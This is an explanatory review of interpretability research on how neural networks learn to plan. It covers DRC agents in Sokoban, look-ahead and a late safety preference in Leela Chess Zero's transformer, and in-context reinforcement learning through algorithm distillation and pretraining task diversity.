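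The levels in these studies have four boxes and four targets on a 10×10 board whose outer squares are all wall. The agent earns 10 for finishing a level and 1 for each box it pushes onto a target. It loses 1 for each box it pushes off a target, and it also loses 0.01 per step in Guez and colleagues' version or 0.1 in some later work. An agent that goes for the nearest reward will often push a box onto a convenient target and block the way to the others.

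Guez and colleagues generated 900,000 training levels, so memorizing solutions would be of little use on new ones. They also filtered levels to make medium and hard sets. The medium set contains levels that a small trained agent failed to solve in ten attempts, and the hard set contains levels that a stronger agent also failed to solve in ten attempts.

### Three layers, run three times

The network is called DRC, for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM. Each layer keeps 32 numbers in memory for every square of the board. To update a square, a layer combines the numbers for that square and its eight neighbours, using the same weights everywhere. In the main version, DRC(3,3), three layers run one after another, and the whole stack runs three times before each move. Each run of the stack is called a tick. This gives the network nine layers of serial computation per move, and it can continue a calculation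 over several moves because its memory carries over from one move to the next.

Nothing in this design represents a tree, a list of candidate moves or the rules of the game. It does suit grid puzzles, though. Each square has its own place in memory, and a push affects only neighbouring squares. Guez and colleagues compared it with other networks on new levels from the unfiltered set:

| Network | Main feature | Solved after 20 million steps | Solved after 1 billion steps |
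|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | Memory laid out like the board | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet | Many convolutional layers, no memory | 14% | 96% |
| Convolutional network | Fewer layers, no memory | 25% | 92% |
| I2A | Simulates 15 steps with a world model | 21% | 84% |
| 1D LSTM(3,3) | Memory with no spatial layout | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC | Network shaped like a search tree | 1% | 57% |
| VIN | Value iteration built in | 12% | 56% |

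The three networks with built-in planning performed worse than an ordinary convolutional network. I2A's original developers had reported 90%, and Guez and colleagues attributed the difference to how they trained it. Built-in planning did help when it closely matched the task. On a simple 32×32 navigation grid, VIN solved 80% of levels after a million steps, while DRC(3,3) solved 30%. By ten million steps, DRC(3,3) solved 99% and VIN solved 97%.

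In Sokoban, networks whose memory had no spatial layout did poorly, and so did networks that repeated too few different layers. One layer run nine times was less effective than three layers run three times, the design called DRC(3,3). A network with nine layers run once learned more slowly but caught up, and when trained on medium levels it overtook DRC(3,3) by 94% to 91.5%. It then solved 80% of the hard levels in under 48 minutes. A tree search program guided by a small DRC network solved 94% of them but took 10 hours.

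Guez and colleagues also varied the number of training levels. With 10,000 levels, DRC(3,3) did 6.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on its training levels, while DRC(1,1), a single layer run once per move, did 33.5 points worse. The larger network generalized better even though it had more capacity to memorize. With only 1,000 levels, agents solved a smaller share even of the levels they trained on. Guez and colleagues suggest that a large set contains enough easy levels to lead an agent towards harder ones, and an agent can't memorize a solution it has never found. This fits the results from graph networks, which also learned to look further ahead when their training included easier problems as well as hard ones.

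The agents could handle more boxes than they had trained with. With seven boxes instead of four, DRC(3,3) lost 3.5% of its performance and DRC(1,1) lost 18.5%. DRC agents also solved about 5% more medium levels if they had to wait a few steps before moving. A network whose memory had no spatial layout gained nothing from waiting.

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour alone, so a large collection of heuristics remained a plausible explanation until researchers looked inside the network.

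### Reading the plan

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas Bush and colleagues trained a DRC(3,3) agent for 250 million steps, and it then solved 97.3% of new levels. For each square, their probes predicted the directions of the agent's next step and next box push from only the 32 numbers that one layer stored for that square. In the second layer, the box-push probe had an F1 score above 91 out of 100 for each of the four directions. A probe given the raw board contents of the square and its eight neighbours instead scored about 41.

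The arrows from all the squares join up into routes from boxes to targets, and these routes change before the agent moves. In one level, the first plan sent a box down a corridor to the nearest target, which would have blocked the corridor and cut off another box and target. A few ticks later, the plan had changed to a longer route that left the corridor open. Bush and colleagues chose such examples by hand, so the examples show that the agent can revise its plans this way, but not how often it does.

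Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. They then edited the agent's activations to represent the short route as never taken and the long route as planned. When they edited the third layer, the agent walked the long route in 98.8% of levels and pushed the box along the long route in 80.6%. Random edits of the same size produced these results in 27.8% and 4.1% of levels.

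Another experiment linked the agent's plan to the benefit of extra thinking steps before acting. A box stands beside a target at the mouth of a corridor, and a second box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box onto the near target earns an immediate reward but blocks the corridor. To solve at least half of these levels, the agent needed no thinking steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, one at 6 squares, two at 10 and three at 14. In the longest corridors, probes showed the planned path growing backwards from the far end. Once the path reached the mouth, the plan for the first push changed. Writing the missing part of the plan into the network by hand could make the agent solve levels of this kind that it otherwise always failed.

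Taufeeque and colleagues ran similar tests on ordinary hard levels, using a DRC(3,3) agent trained for two billion steps. Their probe correctly predicted at least 90% of box pushes 50 steps in advance. Editing the agent's planned pushes changed the direction of a push as intended in 49% of cases. The rate rose to 82.5% when they tried all three other directions and counted any success that didn't immediately jam the box. Editing the agent's planned footsteps had far less effect, so the agent seems to plan mainly for the boxes and fit its walking around them.

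Six thinking steps raised this agent's success rate on medium levels by 4.7%, but the rate declined slightly when the agent waited for more than 16 steps. In the levels it solved only with extra time, the agent put its first box on a target about four steps too early when it didn't have that time. Much of the benefit therefore comes from planning far enough ahead to rule out a greedy first push before making it.

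### How the network builds a route

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque and colleagues later traced the calculation through the weights of the same agent. The network has 96 channels, 32 in each layer, and each channel holds one number for every square. In 59 of them, which they call path channels, a high number means that the agent or a box will leave that square in a particular direction. To test these labels, they wiped what a group of channels had stored from the previous step and let the network refill them from the current board. Wiping the 59 path channels cut the number of levels solved by 57.6%, while wiping the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Wiping a random 37 of the path channels still cut it by 41.3%, so group size doesn't explain the difference.

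Suppose that a box has to go to a target below it and to its right, and that going down and then right is as good as going right and then down. The network settles on one route as follows.

1. **Start.** Filters that respond to the board's contents switch on a few "down" and "right" signals next to the box and next to the target.
2. **Extend.** Over the next few ticks, other weights copy each signal onto the next square, forwards from the box and backwards from the target. Weaker weights carry signals round corners, so a line tends to run straight until something blocks it.
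3. **Stop.** Walls and targets produce negative signals that keep the lines from running through or past them.
4. **Choose.** On the box's own square, "down" and "right" are now almost equally strong, and each suppresses the other. The weights by which "down" reinforces itself are slightly larger, so "down" wins.
5. **Act.** Channels for the agent's movements copy the route, shifted to the squares where the agent must stand to push, and add a path to get there. A last group of channels picks out the next move. As the agent carries out each push, the new view of the board erases that part of the route.

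Two boxes may have to cross the same square in different directions at different times. The network stores the later push in separate long-term channels, which the suppression in step 4 doesn't affect. After the first push, the signal for the later one moves into a short-term channel and can guide the agent.

The same weights let the network abandon a bad route. On a 20×20 level, a line growing backwards from the target reached a fork, continued straight, turned a corner and hit a wall. The wall's negative signal then spread back to the fork, weakening the line, and the other branch grew until it met the line from the box. When Taufeeque and colleagues made the negative values at the wall positive, the network drew its route through the wall. They repeated this edit on similar moments from 512 levels. It kept the network from abandoning the route in 85.1% of cases when applied to the long-term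 channels and 48.9% when applied to the short-term ones, where negative signals also have other functions.

### Planning early and late in training

The agent developed this mechanism early in training. At 10 million steps, the weights through which competing directions suppress each other were still close to zero. By 19 million steps, less than 1% of the way through training, the full pattern was present, and it grew stronger from then on. Four more networks that Taufeeque and colleagues trained from different random starting weights developed similar channels and connections.

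Bush and colleagues examined their agent after every million training steps for the first 50 million. The more accurately they could read its plans, the more additional medium-difficulty levels it solved when given five thinking steps. Both tend to rise during training whether or not one causes the other, so the interventions are better evidence that the plans produce the benefit.

Taufeeque and colleagues tracked the benefit for much longer by comparing success with eight thinking steps and with none. Most of the benefit appeared within 70 million training steps, and it grew a little more until about 200 million. After that, it held steady on hard levels but slowly shrank on medium ones. They speculate that the network learns better heuristics for when to think on medium levels, and so becomes less short-sighted by default. An agent that already pauses when it needs to would gain less from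 being made to pause.

Amortization could produce the same curve. With more training, the network might find a good route in fewer ticks, or learn to recognize common traps without tracing the routes they block. Longer training would then replace some of the thinking steps, much as it replaced search in Hex.

The curve also partly reflects a drop in the number of unsolved levels that extra thinking could help with, since the agent's success on medium levels rose from 47.9% to 76.6% between 100 million and two billion training steps. If the 4.7% gain is in percentage points, six thinking steps still let the fully trained agent solve about a fifth of the medium levels it otherwise failed. The shrinking benefit is therefore poor evidence that the agent came to plan less. Comparing agents from different stages of training could help separate the explanations. Amortization predicts that the plan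 after the first tick keeps improving, while Taufeeque and colleagues' account predicts that the agent increasingly delays its first push on levels where a delay helps.

### Walking in circles to gain time

The trained agent sometimes delays by walking in a small circle and returning to its starting square without touching a box. Each step reduces its reward by 0.1. Training also discounted rewards by 3% per step, so a two-step detour makes everything that follows worth about 6% less. One might have expected two billion steps of training to remove this habit.

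Taufeeque and colleagues argue that training encourages the agent to move in circles because this gives the network time to compute before a push it can't undo. On the medium levels they recorded 13,702 circles, most of which began within the first five steps. On hard levels, the agent's plans were worse at the start of a circle than at the same moment in other episodes (an F1 score of 51 versus 68), and they improved 60% faster per step while it circled. Making the agent wait six steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles. When the researchers replaced each circle with a wait of the same length, the agent then followed its original path for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.

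The researchers also trained new versions of the agent that could stand still, which the original could not. The penalty for waiting ranged from 0.05 to 0.1 per step across these versions, while the penalty for moving stayed at 0.1. The lower the penalty for waiting, the more the agents waited. The total time they spent waiting and circling stayed roughly constant, so waiting had mostly replaced walking in circles. Some circles remained, and a few of those may be mistakes.

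The pacing may not be deliberate, although the researchers describe it that way. A probe for whether the agent was currently in a circle did badly, with an F1 score of 31, so the network may have no internal signal for stalling. Perhaps the agent paces simply because its plan doesn't yet contain a push. Either way, the designers fixed the number of layers per move, and rewards taught the agent to use more runtime compute by making extra moves.

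### The dispute over search

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues tentatively concluded that the agent doesn't search, largely because they couldn't find a value for each plan. A probe that read the whole board could recover the agent's estimate of its future reward almost perfectly, probably by counting the squares in the plan, since the number of steps left largely determines the reward. Probes on single squares were less accurate, and their readings didn't correspond to rival plans. The number of thinking steps a level required was also only weakly related to the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, examined.

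The comparison with A* is weaker evidence than it seems. A* examines positions one at a time, whereas the network extends lines from all the boxes and targets at once. The time the network needs should depend on the length of the routes, as it did in the corridor experiment, and a level with thousands of possible positions may still have short routes.

Studying the weights directly then revealed much of what the probes had missed. Taufeeque and colleagues divide a search algorithm into four parts: a representation of states, a model of which states can follow, a rule for what to explore next and a value for choosing among the results. They found a rough counterpart for each. For example, the extension weights act as a partial world model because they mark the square a box would reach if pushed, and signal strength acts as a crude value.

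Backtracking is the best evidence for search. The network forms a route, and the failure of that route causes the network to replace it with another. This meets the requirement that a choice depend on evaluating several candidates.

However, the evaluation depends mostly on whether a route connects, and hardly at all on how good it is. Taufeeque and colleagues showed this by starting the network with two partly drawn routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer one because its signal arrived stronger. When the longer route was three squares short instead, the network chose the shorter one. Bush and colleagues saw something similar when they removed a wall while the agent was partway through a level, which opened a shortcut. In some levels the agent switched to the shorter route, but in others it kept its old plan, perhaps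 because the network treats a completed route as needing no further work.

The agent searches for a plan that works and usually picks the first strong one it finds, which may not meet the 2024 requirement to select the plan with the highest value.

### Other networks, another game and longer routes

A network doesn't need a memory to form a plan. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a ResNet with more than twice as many parameters as DRC(3,3), and a probe predicted its future box pushes with an F1 score of 84.5. About 80% of the predictions were still right 50 steps ahead. Without memory, the ResNet recomputes its whole plan at every move, mainly in its early and middle layers. It can't use thinking steps and would gain nothing from pacing. After two billion training steps, it solved 97.9% of unfiltered levels, close to DRC(3,3)'s 99.3%, but only 59.4% of medium levels, compared with 76.6% for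 DRC(3,3). DRC(3,3) can continue a plan from one move to the next, which probably accounts for part of that gap.

Even DRC(1,1) forms plans, improves them during thinking steps and paces, though its plans are less accurate over long distances.

The evidence from other games is thinner. In Mini PacMan, where the player collects food in a maze while being chased by ghosts, Guez and colleagues found that DRC learned faster than their ResNets and scored higher. Bush and colleagues report preliminary evidence from probes that a DRC agent plans in this game too. They also point out that Sokoban suits the planning method they found unusually well, because boxes and targets are obvious places to start planning a route from either end. Many tasks have no such fixed points, and Bush and colleagues leave open whether a general-purpose agent would learn to plan in an arbitrary environment.

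DRC(3,3) also struggles with long routes. Its final layers accept only 10×10 boards, so Taufeeque and colleagues replaced them with a simple read-out that works at any size. On a public collection of puzzles, the adapted agent solved 45% of the levels that fit within 10×10 and 13% of those larger in both directions. They then built levels in which the agent only has to push boxes through long zigzag lanes. It solved these up to 15×15 but failed from 16×16 upwards, no matter how many thinking steps it had.

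More time doesn't help because signals in the path channels fade out after spreading 10 to 15 squares, which is far enough for most routes on the training boards. Multiplying the weights that maintain and extend the signals by 1.2 let the agent solve zigzag levels up to 25×25. Larger multipliers can extend the reach further, but they make the network brittle. On one 40×40 board, the signals got stuck in a loop, backtracking stopped working, and the rest of the plan changed at random from step to step.

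## Look-ahead in a chess network, and the habits that override it

The network inside Leela Chess Zero runs once per position, through 15 layers that each have their own weights, and gives a probability for every legal move. Unlike the Sokoban agent, it can't repeat its layers or carry an unfinished plan over to the next move. Developers trained the version described in most of this section on the results of tree searches that used an earlier network, so it is a good test of whether a network that learns from search also learns to look ahead.

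### One token per square

Leela's network is a transformer that treats the 64 squares the way a language model treats the words of a text. Each square has its own list of 768 numbers, which every layer updates. Each layer has 24 attention heads, which carry information from one square to another. At the end, the network scores a move using the numbers for just two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on.

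Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store information about future moves on the squares where those moves take place. To test this, they needed positions where simple rules would probably fail. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single best move and a solution in which the player moves at least twice. They discarded any puzzle in which a tiny network, with 390,000 weights to Leela's roughly 100 million, gave any of the player's moves in the solution a probability above 10%. They also required Leela to give each of those moves at least 50%, and the tiny network to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that each puzzle had one predictable line to look for. About 22,500 puzzles passed.

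### Following one position

In one of these puzzles, White sacrifices a knight on g6, checking Black's king in the corner at h8. Black has to take the knight with a pawn, which opens the h column, and White's rook then moves from d4 to h4 and gives checkmate.

Jenner and colleagues changed the board slightly at h6, which ruined the knight move but hardly affected the tiny network's choice. They then used activation patching to copy activations from the altered board to the original, one square and one layer at a time. In an early layer, copying h6 did the most damage to the knight move, which is unsurprising because the boards differ there. In the middle layers, the most damaging square was h4, where the rook will land on White's next turn. In the late layers, it was g6, the knight's destination.

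The same sequence appeared in the average across the puzzles. In layer 10, disturbing the destination of the follow-up (the player's second move) reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88, enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the first move's destination, the most important remaining square in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55.

Information therefore has to get from h4 to g6, and one attention head in layer 12 moves much of it. Each of the head's 4,096 entries sets how much one square reads from another. Jenner and colleagues set to zero the single entry through which the first move's destination reads from the follow-up's destination. This reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 entries to zero had a much smaller effect.

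Other heads link squares according to how a particular piece moves. A rook head can link h4 to the king's square at h8, for example. Jenner and colleagues identified 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks, out of 360. In puzzles with longer solutions, they blocked the heads that matched the moving piece from carrying information out of the follow-up move's destination square. The log odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking heads for other pieces had little effect.

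The probe that found the follow-up's destination in 92% of puzzles copies the structure of the layer-12 head. Leaving out a constant, it gives each square y the probability

$$\Pr(y\mid t_1)=\mathrm{softmax}_y\big(h_y^{\top}U^{\top}V\,h_{t_1}\big)$$

where h is the list of activations on a square, t₁ is the destination of the first move, and training sets the matrices U and V. The probe was most accurate after layer 12.

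These effects vary widely between puzzles. The filter favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the square the player has just moved to, compared with 47% before filtering. In the remaining puzzles, the effects were much weaker, and the single entry in the layer-12 head mattered less than the other 4,095 together. Jenner told Filan, in *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, that some puzzles showed no effect. In a comment on his post about the work, he wrote that the mechanisms seemed much less common in random positions.

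### Longer lines and rival lines

Cruz tested for look-ahead to later moves, using puzzles where the player moves three or four times. Probes became less accurate with distance, and their accuracy for the player's fourth move was low, though better than on a network with random weights. The layer-12 head also carried information back from the player's third move. It responded most strongly when the opponent captured a piece on its arrival square and the player then moved elsewhere, whether this happened at the start of the line or later. The head therefore seems to have a fairly general function, though it matters more in lines that end in checkmate, while a neighbouring head matters more in other lines.

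None of this shows search, because a network could follow one promising line and fall back on a safe-looking move if that line failed. Cruz's experiment on 609 puzzles with two good first moves provides better evidence. The network gave each of the two moves a probability of about one half, and when Cruz disturbed the follow-up square of one line, it often switched to another. Jenner described a similar, unpublished test to Filan, using a few puzzles with two ways to begin a checkmate. Disturbing one of them left the network's estimate of its winning chances high, but disturbing both reduced it by more than the separate effects would suggest, as if the estimate depended on the better line.

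Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, studied a newer Leela network called BT4. They approximated its layers with simpler units called features, many of which have a recognizable meaning, such as "a pawn of one's own stands here". For each of the network's top two moves, they listed the 100 features that influenced it most. On average, the two lists shared only 7% of their features, and 1.6% when the network strongly preferred one move. Features also affected others on the same list much more than they affected those on the other list.

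The network thus seems to work on candidate moves in parallel. This fits the definition of search used here if each candidate's score depends on its consequences, and Cruz's results suggest that it sometimes does. But there is little evidence that the network actually compares the candidates. The probabilities have to add up to one, so anything that lowers one move's score raises the probability of its rival, even without a comparison. One would also expect separate features in a network that scores each move from its own pair of squares.

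Jenner suspects the network sometimes compares lines of play. He also thinks any such search would be specific to chess, rely heavily on rules of thumb, and might have no representation of the goal of winning. In that case, the network would have learned to search without being a mesa-optimizer.

### Look-ahead or long patterns?

The blogger p.b. argued in the comments on Jenner's post that the network may have learned patterns that span several moves. It might first learn that a knight move to g6 is often good when the king is on h8 and a rook can reach the h column. With more examples it would learn the exceptions, such as a black knight on g2 that guards h4, or a bishop on d2 that can drop back to h6 and block the check. Even if the network never works through the moves in order, disturbing h4 would then hurt its play, because the pattern depends on that square.

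Jenner replied that there is a continuous range between memorizing one pattern and running a general algorithm, and that Leela is probably somewhere in the middle. Leela uses the same attention heads in a wide variety of positions, which is hard to explain if every tactic has its own stored pattern. But he also expects most of the network's weights to store knowledge and patterns. Cruz also couldn't tell planning from sophisticated pattern matching. The difference should show up in combinations that weren't in the training data, because only look-ahead would still work on them.

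In *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), p.b. tried a test of this kind with composed chess problems, which look unlike ordinary games. After filtering, 1,895 problems had exactly one winning move. Leela's network chose that move in slightly more than half of them, and more often when the checkmate was further away. A player who calculates would usually find longer mates harder. The network also estimates the chance of winning, and this estimate was around 40% when it chose the right move and 30% when it didn't. p.b. argued that the estimate should have jumped if the network had found the mate.

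Jenner answered that these problems are so hard that the network often picks the right first move by luck, because the move looks natural, but his own filter was meant to remove such cases. Later measurements also weaken the argument from confidence. Elias Sandmann, Sebastian Lapuschkin and Wojciech Samek, in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that the network's estimate for a position is close to the average of its estimates after each possible move, weighted by the probability of playing that move. So if the network gives a winning move only a 35% probability, its estimate of winning will tend to be modest even if it has worked out the whole line. On puzzles chosen with filters like Jenner's, the estimate averaged 63% for those the network solved and 22% for a group it got wrong, a much larger gap than p.b. found.

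The composed problems still show that the network can choose a winning move without evaluating it as winning. p.b. concluded that deliberate calculation can't account for a substantial part of the network's strength, but accepted that it might occasionally contribute. Jenner also finds it plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of that strength.

Maia-3, another chess transformer, imitates human players and takes a skill rating as an input. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, raised this rating from 700 to 2,500 and found that the attention heads that mattered most for a move were then, on average, in deeper layers. This shift was similar in size for checkmates in one, two and three moves, although it should have been largest for the longest mates if the deeper layers served mainly to extend look-ahead.

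### Solved halfway and then lost

Even where look-ahead is present, it may not decide the move. Sandmann and colleagues used a technique called the logit lens to see what the network would play if it stopped early. They switched off every layer after a chosen one and passed the result to the usual output stage. In games between these shortened networks, strength rose to 993 Elo by layer 5 and only 1,117 by layer 11. It then climbed to 1,670 at layer 13 and 2,268 at layer 14, the last layer, counting from 0.

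One puzzle uses the same idea as the knight sacrifice on g6, with the colours reversed. Black gives up a knight on g3 with check, a pawn takes it, and the rook mates on h6. The network gave these probabilities to three candidate moves:

| After layer | Knight to g3 (wins) | Queen check on g1 | Rook to h6 at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.6% | 6.5% | 0.1% |
| 6 | 26.7% | 22.7% | 2.6% |
| 9 | 19.0% | 49.0% | 9.4% |
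| 12 | 28.0% | 2.7% | 51.7% |
| 13 | 49.2% | 2.1% | 9.6% |
| 14 (final) | 87.5% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

At layer 3 the top-ranked moves were captures. The knight sacrifice first ranked highest at layer 6. It then fell behind a queen check that only loses the queen, returned to the top, fell behind a premature rook move, and ranked highest again in the end.

Sandmann and colleagues found 8,648 puzzles in which the network ranked the right move first after some layer but finally chose another, compared with 23,601 that it solved under similar filters. They call the unsolved ones forgotten puzzles. In all of them, once the right first move has been played for it, the network gives more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves, so it can carry out the rest of the solution. Of these puzzles, 87% involve a sacrifice and 46% end in checkmate. In 68%, the network plays a quiet move instead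 of the right one.

Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner's experiments on the forgotten puzzles to test whether a failure of look-ahead explained the forgetting. Disturbing the follow-up move's destination again had an unusually large effect, though somewhat smaller than in solved puzzles. Probes identified the follow-up move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.

They also tested whether the lost solutions had come from look-ahead. In 2,068 forgotten puzzles, patching showed that look-ahead was present, and the right move still led after layer 13. Cutting the single entry in the layer-12 head made the right move lose its lead in 30% of these puzzles, compared with 10% when they cut the head's other 4,095 entries. Cutting the matching entry in a second head as well raised the figure to 44%. The true share of solutions that came from look-ahead may be higher, because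 the information can take other routes. But the network may have found many of the other solutions with simpler rules, such as a preference for checks.

### A late preference for safety

To find out what displaced the right moves, Sandmann and colleagues used measures of king safety and threats from an old version of Stockfish. For each layer, they calculated how much its preferred moves would change each measure c:

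$$\Delta c_\ell=\sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\big[c(s_m)-c(s)\big]$$

Here π_ℓ(m) is the probability of move m after layer ℓ, s is the current position and s_m is the position after the move. Early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. Later layers gave more weight to protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats. In 63% of forgotten puzzles, the right move still ranked first after the last attention step, so the final feed-forward step, which processes each square separately, must have replaced it with another move.

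Sandmann and colleagues then weakened this preference. They used ordinary positions to find a direction in the activations that makes the network give more weight to the opponent's threats, and pushed the activations the opposite way at layer 13. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, none of which they had used to choose the strength of the push. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that it had missed before and failed 129 that it had solved. Pushes in random directions helped much less.

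This is good evidence that a preference for safety causes many of the failures. But steering also let the network solve about a third of the puzzles in the general set that it hadn't solved at any layer, so it does more than recover solutions the network had already found. Puzzles reward attacking play, so a more aggressive network would do better even without having found the answer first. Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know in detail how the network implements the preference.

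The preference is sound in most positions. The final layer adds about 600 Elo to the network's play, so its adjustments must help far more often than they hurt. The training objective also favors the right moves in the forgotten puzzles. When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on them, the search gave the right move 93% of its visits on average, so the network would have learned the solutions if such positions had come up in training. They probably never did, and the network applied a habit that works well in ordinary games.

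Lin and colleagues describe an even simpler failure in BT4. White can checkmate in one move by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen. The network gives this move a probability of 28.8%, and gives a pawn capture on g7 35.8%. Removing White's pawn on g2, which is irrelevant to the checkmate, raises the probability of the queen move to 91.7%. Suppressing the feature that detects this pawn has almost the same effect. They explain this by saying that the pawn makes White's position look well defended, which shifts the network towards a more conservative move.

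That may be the same kind of safety habit, but it is a single case, and "conservative" is a debatable label for a pawn move that captures a knight and gives check. In this example, the network also responds to relevant facts about the attack. When Lin and colleagues edited a feature so that a black rook appeared to defend h7, the probability of the queen move fell to 9.3%.

### What a small search corrects

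In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, the network's estimate of the winning chances is higher after the right move than after the move it chose. A program that tried both moves and compared the estimates would therefore usually pick the right one. The network can't do this in one pass, because it would have to run again on each new position.

Leela's search program does that. Limited to 8 positions, it found the right move in 54% of forgotten puzzles. It solved 78% with 32 positions and 98% with 800. When the search took its move probabilities from layer 13 instead of the final layer, it solved 75% with only 8 positions. The network's habits therefore slow the search but rarely prevent it from finding the right move.

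A feedforward network trained on search results can learn some look-ahead. Its fixed number of layers limits this look-ahead, which is probably strongest in forcing lines. The network's move depends on both the look-ahead and learned habits, which can favor different moves.

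## How the variety of training tasks decides between memory and procedure

The chess networks and the Sokoban agents each learned one game whose rules never changed. Other agents face tasks that differ in some way they can't see at first, such as where the goal is. A network trained on such tasks can memorize the answers to particular ones or learn a procedure for working out a new one from experience. Which it learns depends heavily on how many different tasks it trains on, and researchers have measured this effect quite precisely in small models.

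### Copying a learner instead of an expert

A reinforcement learner normally adapts to a new task by changing its weights. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, trained a transformer that adapts while its weights stay frozen. Their method has three steps:

1. **Record.** Train a separate reinforcement learner on each of many tasks. Save everything it observes, does and receives as reward, from its first clumsy attempts until it has mastered the task.
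2. **Imitate.** Train one transformer to predict the learner's next action from the history before it. This history must reach back over several episodes, or attempts at the task.
3. **Release.** Freeze the weights and give the transformer a new task with an empty history. Its own actions and rewards fill the history, and it chooses each new action in the light of them.

The training loss is the usual one for imitation:

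$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\sum_{n}\sum_{t}\log P_\theta\big(a_t^{(n)}\mid h_{t-1}^{(n)},\,o_t^{(n)}\big)$$

Here a is the action the learner took at step t of task n, o is what it observed, and h is the history up to then. Nothing in the formula rewards success. But the recorded learner keeps improving, so after three poor episodes the transformer can predict the fourth accurately only if it has learned what slightly better play looks like. On a new task it predicts its own actions in the same way, and so improves.

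The simplest test was Dark Room, a 9×9 grid with an invisible goal. The agent sees only its own coordinates and has 20 steps per episode. Once a reward has revealed the goal, it can go straight there in later episodes. Laskin and colleagues also used a 17×17 version, a version with an invisible key and door (6,561 possible combinations), and a 3D water maze seen as pixels. The transformer improved from episode to episode in all of them. Its final performance matched that of RL², an agent that learns to adapt by direct reinforcement learning over several episodes, in the grids and came within 13% of RL² in the water maze.

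A transformer trained in the same way on expert behaviour alone mostly failed to improve. Expert behaviour goes straight to the goal, so records of it contain no examples of searching. When Laskin and colleagues gave both transformers the history of a half-trained learner to start from, the one trained on expert behaviour stayed at roughly that learner's level, while the other improved to nearly optimal performance.

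They also used a slot-machine problem with ten arms. In training, the rewards were under odd-numbered arms 95% of the time, but in the test they were usually under even-numbered ones. Algorithm distillation did almost as well after this reversal as the source algorithm, a standard formula for balancing exploration against reward. RL² did well only on tasks like those in training, perhaps because it had learned to expect rewards under odd-numbered arms.

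The transformer can also learn faster than the source algorithms it imitates. When Laskin and colleagues kept only every tenth episode of each record, the transformer learned to improve in much larger steps, though the source algorithms still reached slightly higher final scores.

The transformer showed the first signs of improvement when its context held about one episode of history, and it needed two to four episodes to learn a nearly optimal procedure. It also needed many training tasks. In the key-and-door grid, transformers trained on 1, 9 or 18 tasks didn't adapt to new ones at all. Those trained on 37 to 151 tasks adapted a little, and those trained on 1,212 or 2,424 adapted best.

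### An amortized learning procedure

Algorithm distillation amortizes the learning procedure. The transformer learns how to respond to rewards during training, and on a new task it chooses each action in one forward pass. It therefore adapts at runtime but need not search, because it can predict what the learner would do next without comparing the consequences of several actions. The agent does look for the goal, but it does so by moving through the actual room, where every wrong turn uses up a step.

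Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026), in *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, derive what a perfect imitator would compute. The loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match how often the source learner takes each action after a given history. By Bayes' rule, that frequency is an average over tasks:

$$\pi(a\mid x)=\sum_{m}P(m\mid x)\,P_\phi(a\mid x,m)$$

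where x is the history, m is a possible task, and P_φ gives the source learner's behaviour in that task. Suppose there are two possible tasks, and the history makes the first 80% likely. At this stage the learner would go left 90% of the time in the first task and 20% in the second. The imitator goes left with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76. It weighs up which task it is in, but it never asks where going left will lead.

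Under the formula, a network that perfectly fitted a limited number of training tasks would sum over those tasks and treat every new one as a mixture of them. Real transformers do better than this, at least when trained on enough tasks.

### A threshold in the number of tasks

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) investigates how many tasks are enough, using a problem whose ideal answers can be calculated. Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, w. The transformer sees up to 16 inputs x with their outputs y = w·x plus some noise, and predicts each output from the examples before it. Picking up a task from the input in this way, without any change to the network's weights, is called in-context learning.

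Raventós and colleagues drew M training tasks at random from a bell-shaped distribution and compared the transformer with two ideal predictors. One knows only the M training tasks, and the other assumes that w could be anything in the distribution:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{recalls training tasks:}\quad & \hat w=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}\,w^{(i)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}},\qquad E_i=\sum_j\big(y_j-w^{(i)}\!\cdot x_j\big)^2\\[4pt]
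\text{solves new tasks:}\quad & \hat w=\big(X^{\top}X+\sigma^2 I\big)^{-1}X^{\top}y
\end{aligned}$$

The first formula measures how badly each training task fits the examples (E), then averages the tasks, giving the best-fitting ones the most weight. The second is ridge regression, where X contains the inputs, y contains the outputs, and σ² is the variance of the noise.

For example, suppose each task is a single number w, the training tasks were w = 1 and w = 3, the new task is w = 5, and σ² is 0.25. Ridge regression estimates w as 4 after one example with x = 1 and y = 5, and as 4.7 after four such examples. The first predictor estimates w as 3, however many examples it is given.

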